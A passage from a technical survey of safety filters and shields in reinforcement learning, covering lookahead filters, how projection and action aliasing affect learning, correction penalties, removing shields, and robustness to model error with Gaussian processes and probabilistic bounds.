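Here $\pi(s_j)$ is the action that the policy would propose $j$ steps from now, $a_j$ is the action in the filter's plan, and the weights $w_j$ shrink as $j$ grows. The filter estimates future proposals by simulating the policy. With $M=1$, this is the standard filter. The safety conditions are the same for every $M$, so a bad estimate makes the corrections less suitable but doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

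They tested this on a small real drone whose controller tried to fly 1.5 m to either side of its starting point. The filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 m of that point and below 0.5 m/s. They tried the standard filter, the ten-step filter, and a standard filter with an added penalty for rapid changes in the commands, and flew the drone five times with each.

| | Standard filter | Ten-step filter | Standard filter with penalty |
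|---|---|---|---|
| Commands corrected, out of 497 | 76 | 194 | 299 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m | 0.44 m |
| Overall size of the corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m | 2.67 m |
| Overall rate of change of the commands | 30.3 m/s | 6.2 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

The ten-step filter intervened about two and a half times as often as the standard one, but its corrections were smaller and the drone flew much more smoothly, with oscillations near the boundary shrinking from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The penalty was less effective. It also unnecessarily slowed a simulated cart that was moving quickly but safely from side to side, while the other two filters did not intervene.

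Looking ten steps ahead increased computing time by about 60% in simulation. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) avoids part of this extra computation by training a neural network to estimate how much correction will still be needed. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, its filter corrected about half as much on average as a conventional barrier filter and took less computing time than a predictive one. The filter keeps the original barrier condition, so under the paper's assumptions a wrong estimate can't make it unsafe. But a wrong estimate could remove the benefit, and the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement.

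A simpler remedy is to delay handing control back to the policy. *Physical AI* calls for rules that return control without causing excessive switching. For the car, such a rule might return control only when there is enough room for two accelerating steps in a row. The car would brake for three steps, down to 2.5 m/s, before accelerating for two. This would avoid the lurch after the first half second, but the policy would regain control later.

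### Changing actions before an emergency stop

A policy for a robot arm may choose a movement that takes many control steps. If the safeguard checks every step, it can stop the arm halfway through when a person comes too close. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to avoid these emergency stops by checking the whole movement before it begins against everywhere the person might move in the meantime.

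If the movement could trigger a stop, their program changes it in advance. One method, *proactive replacement*, tries random actions until one passes the check. The other, *proactive projection*, shortens the movement to the longest part that looks free of collisions. If neither finds an acceptable action, the arm gets a neutral one, such as staying where it is. The ordinary safeguard still checks every step.

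In simulation, a robot arm with six joints learned to reach for targets near a person. With the ordinary safeguard alone, 2.5% of the policy's actions led to an emergency stop, and up to 7.5% did early in training. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In a set of simpler navigation tasks, projection again prevented most of the stops, but replacement, which searches at random for an acceptable action, often failed to find one.

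Thumm and colleagues also tried to train the policy itself to cause fewer stops. Constrained reinforcement learning, which aims to keep the number of stops below a limit, did not produce a good policy for the arm. Fixed penalties were hard to tune even in a navigation task, where a weak penalty had no effect and a slightly stronger one badly hurt performance.

Their results count only the emergency stops, not the actions that the program changed in advance, so the total number of changed actions may not have fallen. Fewer sudden stops are still useful for an arm working next to a person, because each stop takes time to recover from.

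### Corrections that people can feel

A filter has to find a smooth correction without being able to simulate what a human driver will do next. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of two filters or with none, then another five minutes without help. They knew that they might get assistance in the middle session, but not what kind.

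Both filters used the same learned function $Q(s,a)$. It estimates how close the car will come to leaving the track or hitting an opponent if it takes action $a$ now and then does everything it can to stay safe. $V(s)$ is the value of $Q$ for the best available action. The "last-resort" filter left the driver alone until $V$ reached zero, then took over completely. The smoother filter kept the driver's action if

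$$Q(s,a) \ge (1-\eta)\,V(s), \qquad \eta = 0.3.$$

As in the barrier condition for the car, $\eta$ limits how much of the margin the driver can use up in one step, which here lasts a thirtieth of a second. When an action failed this test, the filter checked 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and executed the one closest to the driver's that passed.

The smoother filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, 30.3% of the time compared with 19.7%. But the smoother filter changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. It also produced less jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Drivers who had it felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. They had almost no accidents,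 far fewer than the drivers without help, though the difference in accidents between the two filters wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers tested ten values of $\eta$, letting a trained policy drive for ten minutes at each. Lower values gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's inputs more. With equal weight on the size of the changes, the smoothness of the inputs and the jerk, 0.3 did best. Someone who cared mainly about leaving the driver's inputs alone would choose a higher value.

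The filter doesn't provide a hard guarantee, because $Q$ is a neural network's estimate. When Oh, Lidard and colleagues searched the whole range of actions for the one closest to the driver's, safety suffered. Restricting the search to the line from the driver's action to the fallback compensated for some of the network's errors, but the correction isn't always the smallest that would meet the condition.

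Drivers may also have come to rely on the help. In the final session, both groups that had used a filter got slower again, while the group that had never had one continued to improve. These differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers suggest adding cues that coach drivers before the filter has to act.

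## How does a safeguard affect learning?

A learner improves by connecting its actions to the rewards that follow. A safeguard disturbs this connection whenever it changes an action. For example, if the learner proposes to accelerate but the safeguard makes the car brake, the learner receives the reward for braking. This could slow learning or leave the learner with a worse policy than it would have found without the safeguard. It could also help, because a learner that never crashes has more time to practise everything else. Researchers have seen all these effects, sometimes in the same set of experiments.

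### Why projection might spoil learning

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, can miss the best safe action. Suppose a car is 16 m from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, and the safeguard allows an acceleration of at most 0.87 m/s². The learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates are 10 for accelerating at 2 m/s², 7 for coasting and 6 for accelerating at 0.87 m/s². Coasting has a higher estimate than the gentle acceleration because a car that uses up its whole safety margin must then brake fully. Projection still chooses 0.87 m/s² because it is the closest allowed acceleration to 2 m/s².

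The estimate of 10 is also a guess, because the safeguard never lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s² here and the learner has no data on what would happen. Gros and colleagues recommend picking the safe action with the highest estimate, instead of picking the action with the highest estimate overall and projecting it onto the safe set. The learner must also consider only safe actions when it updates its estimates, because each update uses the value of the best next action. If the estimates are right for the safe actions, this method gives the best safe policy.

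*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the return, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. Projection interferes with this too, because a small change in the proposed action may not change the executed one. Gros and colleagues derive a correction for policies that always propose the same action in a given state:

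$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta^{\text{exec}}(s) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, M(s).$$

The matrix $M$ removes the directions that the safeguard blocks, and a learner that leaves it out follows a biased gradient. The car chooses only one number, so $M$ is 1 when the proposal is safe and 0 when the safeguard projects it. The correct gradient is therefore zero whenever the safeguard projects the proposal, which leaves the learner with no signal for improving it.

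Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argue that projection removes any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm had. They use masking instead, so the learner samples only from the safe part of the policy's probability distribution. They prove that their algorithm then converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Their proof requires the set of safe actions to have at least some minimum size in every state. This condition fails when a car has no margin left and full braking is its only safe action.

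In a simulation by Suttle and colleagues, a quadcopter had to fly around an obstacle to a goal. The version that sampled safe actions reached the goal. The version that projected its actions stayed safe, but it reached the goal only when the obstacle was absent or out of the way, and never when the obstacle was directly between start and goal. Suttle and colleagues suspect that this learner was still solving the problem without the obstacle, and that projection kept pushing it off its path. The two versions also used differently shaped probability distributions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

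### The safeguard as part of the environment

There is a simple reply to this worry. From the learner's side, a fixed safeguard and the real system together behave like any other environment: a proposal goes in, and a new state and a reward come out. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the proposal, so the combination is itself an MDP. Oh and colleagues call it the *filtered MDP*. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the safeguard executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, then

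$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

In the car's filtered MDP, the action named "accelerate at 2 m/s²" accelerates the car at 0.87 m/s² in this state. An algorithm that converges on every MDP of this kind will converge on this one without modification.

However, the safeguard's behaviour must not change during training. Alshiekh and colleagues, who made the same argument for shields, require the replacement action to follow a fixed probability distribution. For example, a shield may pick a safe action at random as long as the odds in a given situation stay the same. If the shield uses a timer, the state must include the timer. A predictive filter that sometimes continues with an old plan creates a similar difficulty, because the executed action then depends on something the learner can't see. A filter that improves its model as data comes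 in keeps changing the problem the learner is trying to solve.

Convergence guarantees still hold under projection if the learner treats its proposals as the actions, and if the other conditions of the original convergence proof, such as sufficient exploration, are still met with the safeguard in place.

### Why the best safe policy is still within reach

Convergence alone would be little comfort if the learner converged to something poor. Oh and colleagues prove that it needn't, provided the safeguard is least restrictive, so that it uses the largest possible safe set and never alters a safe action. They also assume that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the safeguard changes over time. Their theorem has three parts:

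1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered MDP, when run through the same safeguard, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve on the real system.

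The first part is the induction proof again. The third follows from an equation for the best achievable return from each state, $V(s)$. In the filtered MDP, this is

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over every possible proposal, safe or not. Each proposal results in some safe action. Each safe action is also available, because the learner can get it by proposing it. Trying every proposal therefore amounts to trying exactly the safe actions, and the equation is the same as the one for the original problem restricted to safe actions. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable returns are equal.

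The theorem doesn't require the learned policy to propose safe actions. The policy could propose full acceleration toward every wall and still be optimal, if the safeguard happened to substitute the best safe action each time. The theorem therefore applies only to the policy and the safeguard together.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside the wall. The researchers trained every method five times with different random seeds.

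The car's sensors produce 40 or more numbers at each step, far too many to compute the safe set exactly. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter, like model predictive shielding, simulates the fallback policy for up to 100 steps.

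The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because the network's estimates are imperfect, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. One baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), the learning algorithm the filtered versions also used, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep the average number of violations within a limit.

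The filters didn't reduce the final returns. In the Goal task, both filtered versions did as well as the unfiltered learner. In the Circle task, the version with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that chasing speed in this task constantly leads an unguarded learner into the wall, so the filter prevents a lot of wasted practice. In the Goal task, the direct route is often clear, and the filter made less difference to learning speed.

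These results agree with the theorem but test it only loosely, because the theorem assumes a perfect filter and neither filter is perfect. The comparison of learning speeds also leaves out the training of the fallback, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks. The violation counts, too, cover only the task training. An engineer who trains many policies for the same machine can reuse the fallback, so the extra steps matter most to someone who needs only one policy.

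### When the safeguard is too strict

By the same argument, a stricter safeguard, which executes only some of the safe actions, can limit how well the learner performs. The maximum in the equation then runs over those actions alone, so the learner can do no better than the best policy the safeguard permits. For example, if the car's safe set excludes speeds above 10 m/s, the car cannot travel a kilometre in under 100 seconds, however long it trains. A barrier condition that forbids coasting 16 m from the wall has a similar effect if coasting is the best choice there.

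The size of the loss depends on the task. A strict speed limit causes no loss if the car has to drive slowly for other reasons.

However, altering safe actions need not reduce performance in the limit. Suppose a safeguard rescales the whole range of proposals to fit the safe range. It changes nearly every action, so it isn't least restrictive. But each safe action still results from some proposal, so the maximum covers the same actions as before, and the learner only has to find out which proposal produces which action.

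### Many proposals, one action

The equation describes the best policy but not how a learner would find it. At 16 m from the wall, projection turns every proposal between 0.87 and 2 m/s² into 0.87. A learner that proposes 2 and then tries 1.5 sees the same next state and the same reward. If coasting were best, the learner would have to lower its proposal below 0.87 before anything changed, and small steps within that range would not show that lower proposals are better.

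*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. When an action consists of several numbers, the learner loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the set of safe actions. If the car's policy also chose steering, and the safeguard limited only acceleration, the policy could still learn to steer. The learner loses more of the gradient at a corner of the set, where several limits apply at once.

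In one example, a simulated quadrotor has to balance, and the best action in the single state considered is safe. After 50 updates without a safeguard, the policy had found that action. With projection, the policy got better until it proposed an unsafe action at which the gradient could no longer improve it. Projecting that unsafe action still didn't give the best action.

This is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. Aliasing doesn't lower the best achievable return, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state will eventually discover that coasting is better. Gradient methods, however, are usually guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, and every point in a flat region of aliased proposals meets that condition. The guarantee carries over to the filtered MDP, but the learner may converge to a poor policy, as it may on any MDP with flat regions.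 The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes, a question Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

So far the safeguard has been outside the learner. Designers can also build it into the policy as a final layer, so that the policy outputs only safe actions and the learner computes its gradient through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. Their proof uses much the same fact as above, that every safe action results from at least one proposal.

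The difference appears during training. Many algorithms train an *actor* network, which is the policy, and a *critic* network, which estimates the return that follows an action. Training moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. With the safeguard outside the policy, the critic's estimates for aliased proposals gradually become equal, but its remaining errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow. With the safeguard inside the policy, the blocked part of the gradient is exactly zero from the start, because the learner calculates it from the projection itself, using the matrix $M$ of Gros and colleagues.

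For some algorithms, the choice makes no difference. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements make identical updates if the policy samples its actions from a distribution and the critic estimates the value of states instead of actions. In their tests with one such algorithm, A2C, the two arrangements produced identical results.

They tested three remedies for aliasing. With the safeguard outside the policy, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. With the safeguard inside the policy, a reward penalty doesn't restore the missing gradient, so they tried two other methods. One adds the squared correction directly to the quantity that the actor minimizes, which moves an unsafe proposal only to the edge of the set of safe actions. The other, which they introduced, trains a second critic to predict all future penalties and can move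 the proposal into the interior of that set.

The table shows average returns with TD3, an algorithm whose policy proposes a single action in each state. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Outside, no remedy | Outside, reward penalty | Inside, no remedy | Inside, extra loss | Inside, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
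| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Driving past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a home's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Building the safeguard into the policy without a remedy did clearly worse than leaving it outside on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. Adding a remedy brought it level with the outside safeguard or better. The results with remedies are somewhat inflated, because each is the best from four penalty weights and results varied a lot from run to run. Building the safeguard into the policy also took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as much computing time. For most users, leaving the safeguard outside is therefore the sensible place to start.

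### Corrections that preserve the gradient

Aliasing harms learning most when the learner relies on exact gradients. Some simulators can calculate how the reward would change with each action, so the learner doesn't have to estimate it by trial and error. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combines such simulators with safeguards. The gradient has to pass backwards through the safeguard to reach the policy, and projection removes part of it.

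Their main alternative to projection is the *ray mask*, an existing method that pulls every action towards the centre of the safe actions by just enough to make the whole range fit. For the car, the safe actions run from −5 to 0.87 m/s², with their centre at −2.06. A proposal of 2 becomes 0.87, and a proposal of 1.5 becomes 0.51. The two proposals now have different results, so the learner can tell which is better. Like other methods that rescale the whole range, the ray mask also changes safe actions, so a policy has to learn to propose 0.79 in order to coast.

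Walter and colleagues trained policies ten times on each of three tasks. With SHAC, an algorithm that uses the simulator's gradients, two of the ten pendulum runs got stuck under projection, one without a safeguard and none under the ray mask. In balancing a quadrotor, the average return was −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding the squared correction to the policy's loss, one of the remedies above, made projection perform as well as training without a safeguard.

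In the third task, managing a home's battery and heat pump, the effect of a safeguard depended heavily on the algorithm it was combined with. The ray mask improved SHAC's average return from about −114,000 to −8,800, probably by keeping its exploration within sensible limits. For PPO, a common algorithm that estimates gradients from trials, the same ray mask lowered the return from about −2,700 to −339,000, while projection left it about the same. Walter and colleagues point out that the best actions in this task often lie on the edge of the safe set. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to that edge, while the ray mask moves only the most extreme proposals there.

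Another option is to ignore the ray mask when calculating the gradient, as if the system had executed the proposed action unchanged. In tests, this was fast and worked well when the best action was safe, but on every task some runs failed to converge. Safeguarding still slowed training. On the pendulum, training took four and a half to five times as long with projection and seven and a half to ten times as long with the ray mask.

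### Which action should the learner remember?

After each step, a learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the safeguard changed the action, the learner can store either the action it proposed or the one the safeguard substituted. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the right choice depends on the learning algorithm.

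*On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from actions that the current policy chose, and their updates use the probability it gave them. When a safeguard replaces an action, these algorithms must store the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, because the policy didn't choose the executed action and may have given it almost no probability. The argument about the filtered MDP also requires storing the proposed action.

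*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any source of data, including another controller. They can store either the proposed action or the executed one. Storing the executed action treats the safeguard as an expert giving a demonstration, and each record accurately describes how the real system responds. But the records then contain no unsafe proposals, so the learner gets no evidence that such proposals don't work as it expects. It may keep overrating them, as in the example of the car whose estimate for accelerating at 2 m/s² was a guess.

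Off-policy algorithms don't always learn well with a safeguard. Oh and colleagues got good results with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, by storing the proposed actions. Walter and colleagues also ran SAC without giving it information about the corrections. On the pendulum, its average return was −14 without a safeguard and −1,083 with projection. With projection, it did well at first and then diverged, which they attribute to SAC's dependence on the probability of the chosen action. The two experiments differed in both the task and the type of correction, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

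### Penalties for corrections

A designer can reduce both aliasing and the learner's reliance on the safeguard by charging for each correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2.$$

In the car's case, a proposal of 2 m/s² receives a penalty of $1.27\alpha$ and a proposal of 1.5 m/s² receives $0.39\alpha$, so the learner can tell them apart again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that, unlike the usual penalty for violations, this one arrives before anything has gone wrong, and its size reflects how unsafe the proposal was. In their experiments, penalizing the squared size of the correction worked best.

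In principle, this penalty does not lower the best achievable return under projection. Any policy that gets corrected could have proposed the executed action itself, with the same result and no penalty, so a policy that achieves the best return gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions. During training, however, a learner explores by adding randomness to its actions. If the best action lies on the edge of the safe set, some of its attempts will cross the edge and reduce its reward. A large penalty can then drive it away from the best action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the weight $\alpha$ affects the final behaviour and that training is not guaranteed to produce a policy that always proposes safe actions.

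In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, the results were sensitive to the penalty's weight. With TD3 and the safeguard outside the policy, the largest penalty they tried eliminated corrections on the pendulum but lowered the average return from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C on the same task, a moderate penalty improved the return from −177 to −25. On the obstacle course, A2C did best with no penalty. Larger penalties raised the average number of corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19 to −50 or worse.

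### Train with the safeguard or add it later?

A designer could avoid all these complications by training in a simulator without a safeguard and adding one at the end. The safeguard would then correct the policy for the first time when the controller is in use. Walter and colleagues warn that the policy won't have learned any safe alternative to the actions the safeguard blocks.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied how a safeguard affects learning with a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, in simulation and in real flight. The drone had to follow a reference path while a predictive filter kept it within limits. A PPO controller trained without the filter, and without penalties for violations, followed the path poorly once the filter was switched on. A controller trained with the filter and a correction penalty flew more smoothly and followed the path better. They found that training with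 the filter required less data, eliminated violations during training and reduced chattering. Brorholt and colleagues found a similar pattern in their cruise-control experiment.

To prevent violations from the first step, each episode must also start in a state from which the filter can keep the system safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues pick a random starting state and check whether the filter can find a safe plan from it. If it can't, they pick another. This keeps the learner from wasting episodes on starting states where the filter can't find a safe plan, and it doesn't require a description of the whole safe set.

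### Taking the safeguard away

A policy that has always had a safeguard may not have learned to be safe. If the safeguard offers only safe actions, the policy never tries unsafe ones and so never learns to avoid them. This matters only if the safeguard is removed, which a designer might want to do if it is too strict or makes the finished system harder to analyse.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested what happens when a shield is removed during training. They used six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps, in which the agent can't see the full state. Their shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In one version they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, and in another they applied it with a probability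 that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield abruptly left the agent safer than one that had never had a shield, but still far from safe. Phasing the shield out worked much better, probably because the agent received occasional penalties while the shield still prevented most accidents. However, there were still five violations, compared with none with the shield, and the agent learned partly from real failures. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield only where failures would be unfortunate but not critical.

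Their tasks also show when a shield speeds up learning. In the maze, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it received its first rewards early and learning was much faster. In another task, the agent had to escape from a faster robot. The shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to only 8%, and it improved learning only slightly. It rarely blocked a move, and those it did block would seldom have led to a collision.

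The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues keeps the safeguard permanently and continues training the neural controller while it is in use. Each time the fallback takes over, the system retrains the controller to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. The fallback takes over less often if this retraining works, and it still keeps the system safe, though with worse performance, if the retraining fails.

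## What if the model is wrong or the safeguard is itself learned?

Suppose a safeguard uses a model in which a car can brake at up to 5 m/s². The car is moving at 10 m/s and is 10 m from a wall, so it is on the edge of its safe set and full braking should stop it just in time. But the brakes have worn and can manage only 4 m/s², so the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s despite braking fully. The induction proof is correct, but its guarantee holds only if the car can brake at 5 m/s².

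If the designer knows that worn brakes still reach 4 m/s², the safeguard can use that figure and the car is safe again. The safeguard then allows 12.5 m for stopping from 10 m/s instead of 10 m, so it steps in earlier, even when the brakes are new. Designers who don't know such a limit have to estimate it from data, and some replace whole parts of the safeguard with neural networks, which also changes what the guarantee covers.

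### Planning for the worst case

Control engineers write $w$ for whatever the model leaves open about the next step, such as wind, load or brake wear, and $W$ for the range of values they consider possible. The states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$ are then

$$N(s,a) = \{f(s,a,w) : w \in W\}.$$

A safe set is *robust* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set for every $w$ in $W$. The same action has to work for every $w$ because the safeguard selects it before $w$ is observed. The same induction proof works with this larger $N(s,a)$, so the guarantee is still hard.

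Planning for the weakest braking in the assumed range reduces performance. If the car's sensors reach only 10 m ahead, assuming braking of 4 m/s² limits it to 8.9 m/s. The guarantee also holds only within the assumed range. A safeguard designed for 4 m/s² can still let a car that brakes at 3.9 m/s² hit the wall, though only at about 1.6 m/s.

Some errors are not a matter of a wrong number. Real brakes take time to respond, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. A model in which braking starts at once leaves this out completely. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove when a designer can get away with such a simplified model. They start from a barrier condition for the simplified system and add a margin $\eta > 0$:

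$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) + \eta.$$

Here $x$ is the slow part of the state, such as the position of a robot arm, and $\pi$ is the controller. The fast part, such as the current in the arm's motors, must settle quickly whenever the slow part holds still. If it settles fast enough, the full system also has a set of states that it never leaves, and the arm is safe in all of them. This set limits how far the motor currents may start from their settled values, and it grows as the motors get faster.

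Di Gregorio and colleagues tested this in simulation on a two-joint arm with motors and a six-joint industrial arm. For the industrial arm, the fast part was an optimization program that had not finished its calculation when a command was due, so the same theory covers some delays in the safeguard's own software.

### Learning how wrong the model is

A worst-case range chosen in advance is often much too wide. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input, can narrow it with data. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and larger away from them. Suppose that, after a few test stops, the model predicts braking of 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. A safeguard that allows for three standard deviations assumes braking of 4.1 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 12.2 m from 10 m/s. If more stops reduce the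 standard deviation to 0.1, that distance falls to 10.6 m. However, if all the stops were on dry roads and the model has no input for the road surface, it will give the same prediction and standard deviation on ice.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2019) used Gaussian processes this way in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their safeguard estimates the disturbance from data, computes a Hamilton-Jacobi safe set for it, and overrides the learner when the machine is about to leave that set. It also compares its predictions with the machine's actual behaviour and intervenes earlier if they stop matching. They tested it on a real quadrotor that was learning to fly by reinforcement learning. Although the safeguard modelled the drone as a single moving point, the drone learned a suitable controller without crashing. It also retreated to safety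 when a strong disturbance was introduced during flight.

That comparison with reality matters because the safe set is only as reliable as the disturbance estimate. A gust can make the estimate wrong at once, but the Gaussian process needs new data to correct it.

Computing a full safe set is impractical for systems with many variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead combines a Gaussian process with model predictive shielding. The designer supplies a simple fallback controller and a region in which it keeps the system safe under every allowed disturbance. Like Bastani's, the safeguard simulates the policy's action and then the fallback, but at each step it predicts an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single state. It allows the action only if every ellipsoid is within the safety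 limits and the last one is inside the fallback's region.

Each new measurement improves the Gaussian process, and the policy trains in simulation on it, where crashes are harmless. But finding the region where the fallback works already requires a reasonable model of the system's motion near the resting point.

Calculating the ellipsoids by formula avoids the many simulations that random sampling would require. With sampling, the safeguard would need about 46,000 simulated runs without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000. In a speed test on a cart and pole with a 100-step look-ahead, the formula took 6.5 seconds, while just 5,000 samples took 116 seconds.

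Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training there were no violations on any task, but there were some early on, because the Gaussian process had too little data for its confidence bounds to be right. The safeguard therefore loses the advantage that matters most for a learner, which is protection from the first step onward.

The tenth task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 observed variables. The safeguard overrode the policy at every step because the fallback's region was too small to leave the policy any freedom. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright but nothing for moving forward. Gaussian processes also need more computation as the number of variables grows, and the researchers consider them difficult to use above about 20.

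The proof has weak points too. It assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution, but in the researchers' checks on the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the distribution was detectably lopsided at every step from the 12th to the 20th, the last one tested. The method also sizes its ellipsoids with a formula for a single variable. With four variables, as on the cart and pole, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of a normal distribution contains only about 99.2%. The clean results at the end of training are therefore better evidence for the method than the stated bound is.

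### How long does a probability last?

Once a guarantee is a probability, its meaning depends on the time it covers. Suppose a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps. At ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so the chance of at least one failure in that hour is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{36{,}000} \approx 0.97.$$

If a controller takes 10 steps per second and failures are independent, a safeguard that is 99.99% reliable per step has about a 97% chance of failing at least once within an hour. To keep the hourly risk to 1%, the chance of failure per step would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million.

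Goodall and Belardinelli give each step $t$ an allowed probability of failure, $\epsilon_t$. The sum of these limits the chance of failure over the whole run, whether or not the steps are independent. For the hopping robot, $\epsilon_t$ was 1 in 10,000 and the run had 1,000 steps, so the method guarantees only a 90% chance of a safe run.

The total can stay small even for an endless run if the allowance shrinks over time, for example as

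$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the allowance after an hour is less than one in a trillion per step. By the single-variable formula, this requires enlarging the ellipsoids only from 3.7 to about 7 standard deviations. That figure relies on the normal distribution being right for events that almost never happen. The researchers' checks of the distribution used 5,000 samples each, far too few to test this.

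Uncertainty about a constant, such as the strength of a car's brakes, does not build up with time. A bound that is right at the first step is right at every later step, so a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong is still 0.1% after an hour. Uncertainty about wind does build up, because each second can bring a new gust. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem therefore has a separate probability for the case where the Gaussian process's bounds are wrong from the start.

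### Certifying a safe set from data

Goodall and Belardinelli's method requires the designer to supply a region where the fallback is safe. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, start with a small safe set and enlarge it using data. They look for a set where, from every state, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

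They assume that the designer knows a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, which are numbers computed from the state and action, and that the probabilities of the next state are linear in these features. The chance of staying in the set is then linear in them as well, so ordinary regression can estimate it. For a candidate set, their algorithm works backwards from the last step, where the probability is 1 inside the set and 0 outside:

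$$p_j(s) = \max_a \big[\hat\theta_j \cdot \phi(s,a) - \beta_j\,\sigma_j(s,a)\big] \quad \text{for } s \text{ in the set, limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

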